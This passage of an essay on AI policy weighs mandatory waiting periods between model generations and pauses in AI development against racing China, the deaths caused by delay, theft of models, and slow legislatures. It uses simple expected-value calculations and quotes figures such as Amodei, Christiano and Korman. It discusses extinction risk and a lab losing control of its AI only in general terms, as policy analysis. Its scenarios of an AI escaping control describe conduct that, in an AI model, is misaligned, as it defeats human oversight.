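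The waiting period would slow today's pace of development only a little, but it would greatly slow an intelligence explosion. With a wait of 60 days for each generation, a lab could go through at most six generations in a year, however fast its AI worked. With 90 days, it could go through four. Coxon's claim about decades of progress in months implies at least twenty years of progress in one year, so each generation would have to deliver about three to five years' worth. The limit would work only if the law defined a "new model" well, because otherwise a lab could avoid the wait by continuously improving one model.

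Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of one doubling period. Researchers could fix known problems in that time, but it is far too short for them to invent a new science of alignment.

Others wanted much more. The AI Futures team asked for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he had drafted with Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But a waiting period is a short pause, so he disagrees with the AI Futures team mostly about how long a pause should last and whether other countries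 would have to join.

### The cost of a false alarm

If AI turns out to be safe or slow to arrive, holding it back delays new medicines and other benefits for nothing. On expected deaths alone, a slowdown is worthwhile if

reduction in extinction risk × 8 billion > deaths from delaying AI's benefits

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, and if it could prevent 10%, 6 million more. The table shows how much a slowdown would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save as many lives as would be lost to the delay, counting only people alive today.

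| Delay to AI's benefits | If AI would prevent 1% of deaths | If AI would prevent 10% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0075 percentage points | 0.075 points |
| 10 years | 0.075 points | 0.75 points |
| 15 years | 0.11 points | 1.1 points |

Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could accept the 15-year delay if it removed a ninth of the risk. If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, someone who agrees with the median superforecaster of 2022, who gave 0.38%, could accept a one-year delay but not a ten-year one, because even removing all of the risk wouldn't make up for the deaths during the delay. The case for a long slowdown therefore depends much more on the disputed probabilities than the case for a short one. The calculation leaves out poverty, lost freedom and the harm of frightening people. A false alarm in 2027 would also make the public less likely to believe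 a true one in 2035.

The slowdown also has to reduce the risk, and Bessent's objection is that it wouldn't. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that American labs have a 10% chance of causing extinction if they race and 5% if they slow down. Chinese labs overtake them with probability q, and then the risk is 12%. Slowing down reduces the total risk if

5% × (1 − q) + 12% × q < 10%

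which holds as long as q is below about 71%. If Chinese labs were no more dangerous than American ones in a hurry, slowing down would never increase the risk of extinction in this example. Bessent and Amodei also fear what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI that worked perfectly, and for that fear even a small chance of being overtaken matters.

According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that if a lab built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it, there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the methods behind it. The lab would then have given up its lead without keeping the technology out of other people's hands. This is a reason to improve security first and to slow down before the dangerous system exists, when there is less to steal.

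### The cost of waiting for proof

People who want to wait expect clear warnings before a catastrophe. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira debates this view with Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who once worried about AI doom. Korman now expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop the development of superintelligence. If a company lost control of its AI, he says, the government could use force against it. Shapira replies that he can't see anyone with a "big red button" at all the AI companies.

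Korman is probably right that smaller accidents will come first, and the break-ins of 2026 are an example. Waiting is safe, however, only if

time from a clear warning to the point of no return > time needed to respond

and legislatures are slow. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a law takes two years to pass and time horizons double every four months, models will be able to do tasks 64 times as long by the time it takes effect. A company can react much faster than Congress, but it may not want to.

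Amodei concedes that acting early is also hard. When the effects of AI were not yet visible, nobody knew exactly what to regulate, so many safety advocates asked for measures that would let governments react quickly later. The same approach makes sense when the date is uncertain. A law passed now could state what evidence would trigger a waiting period and give a regulator the power to impose it, so that lawmakers would not have to start drafting after the warning.

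Better security and embedded evaluators also meet Zvi's standard, because they would help in 2027 and still be useful if self-improvement began in 2036. A pause that expired automatically at the end of 2027 would not help in the later case, because it would have ended years earlier. Leaving a lab can also work for both dates if the person can go back. Coxon hasn't ruled out returning, although a lab may not want him.
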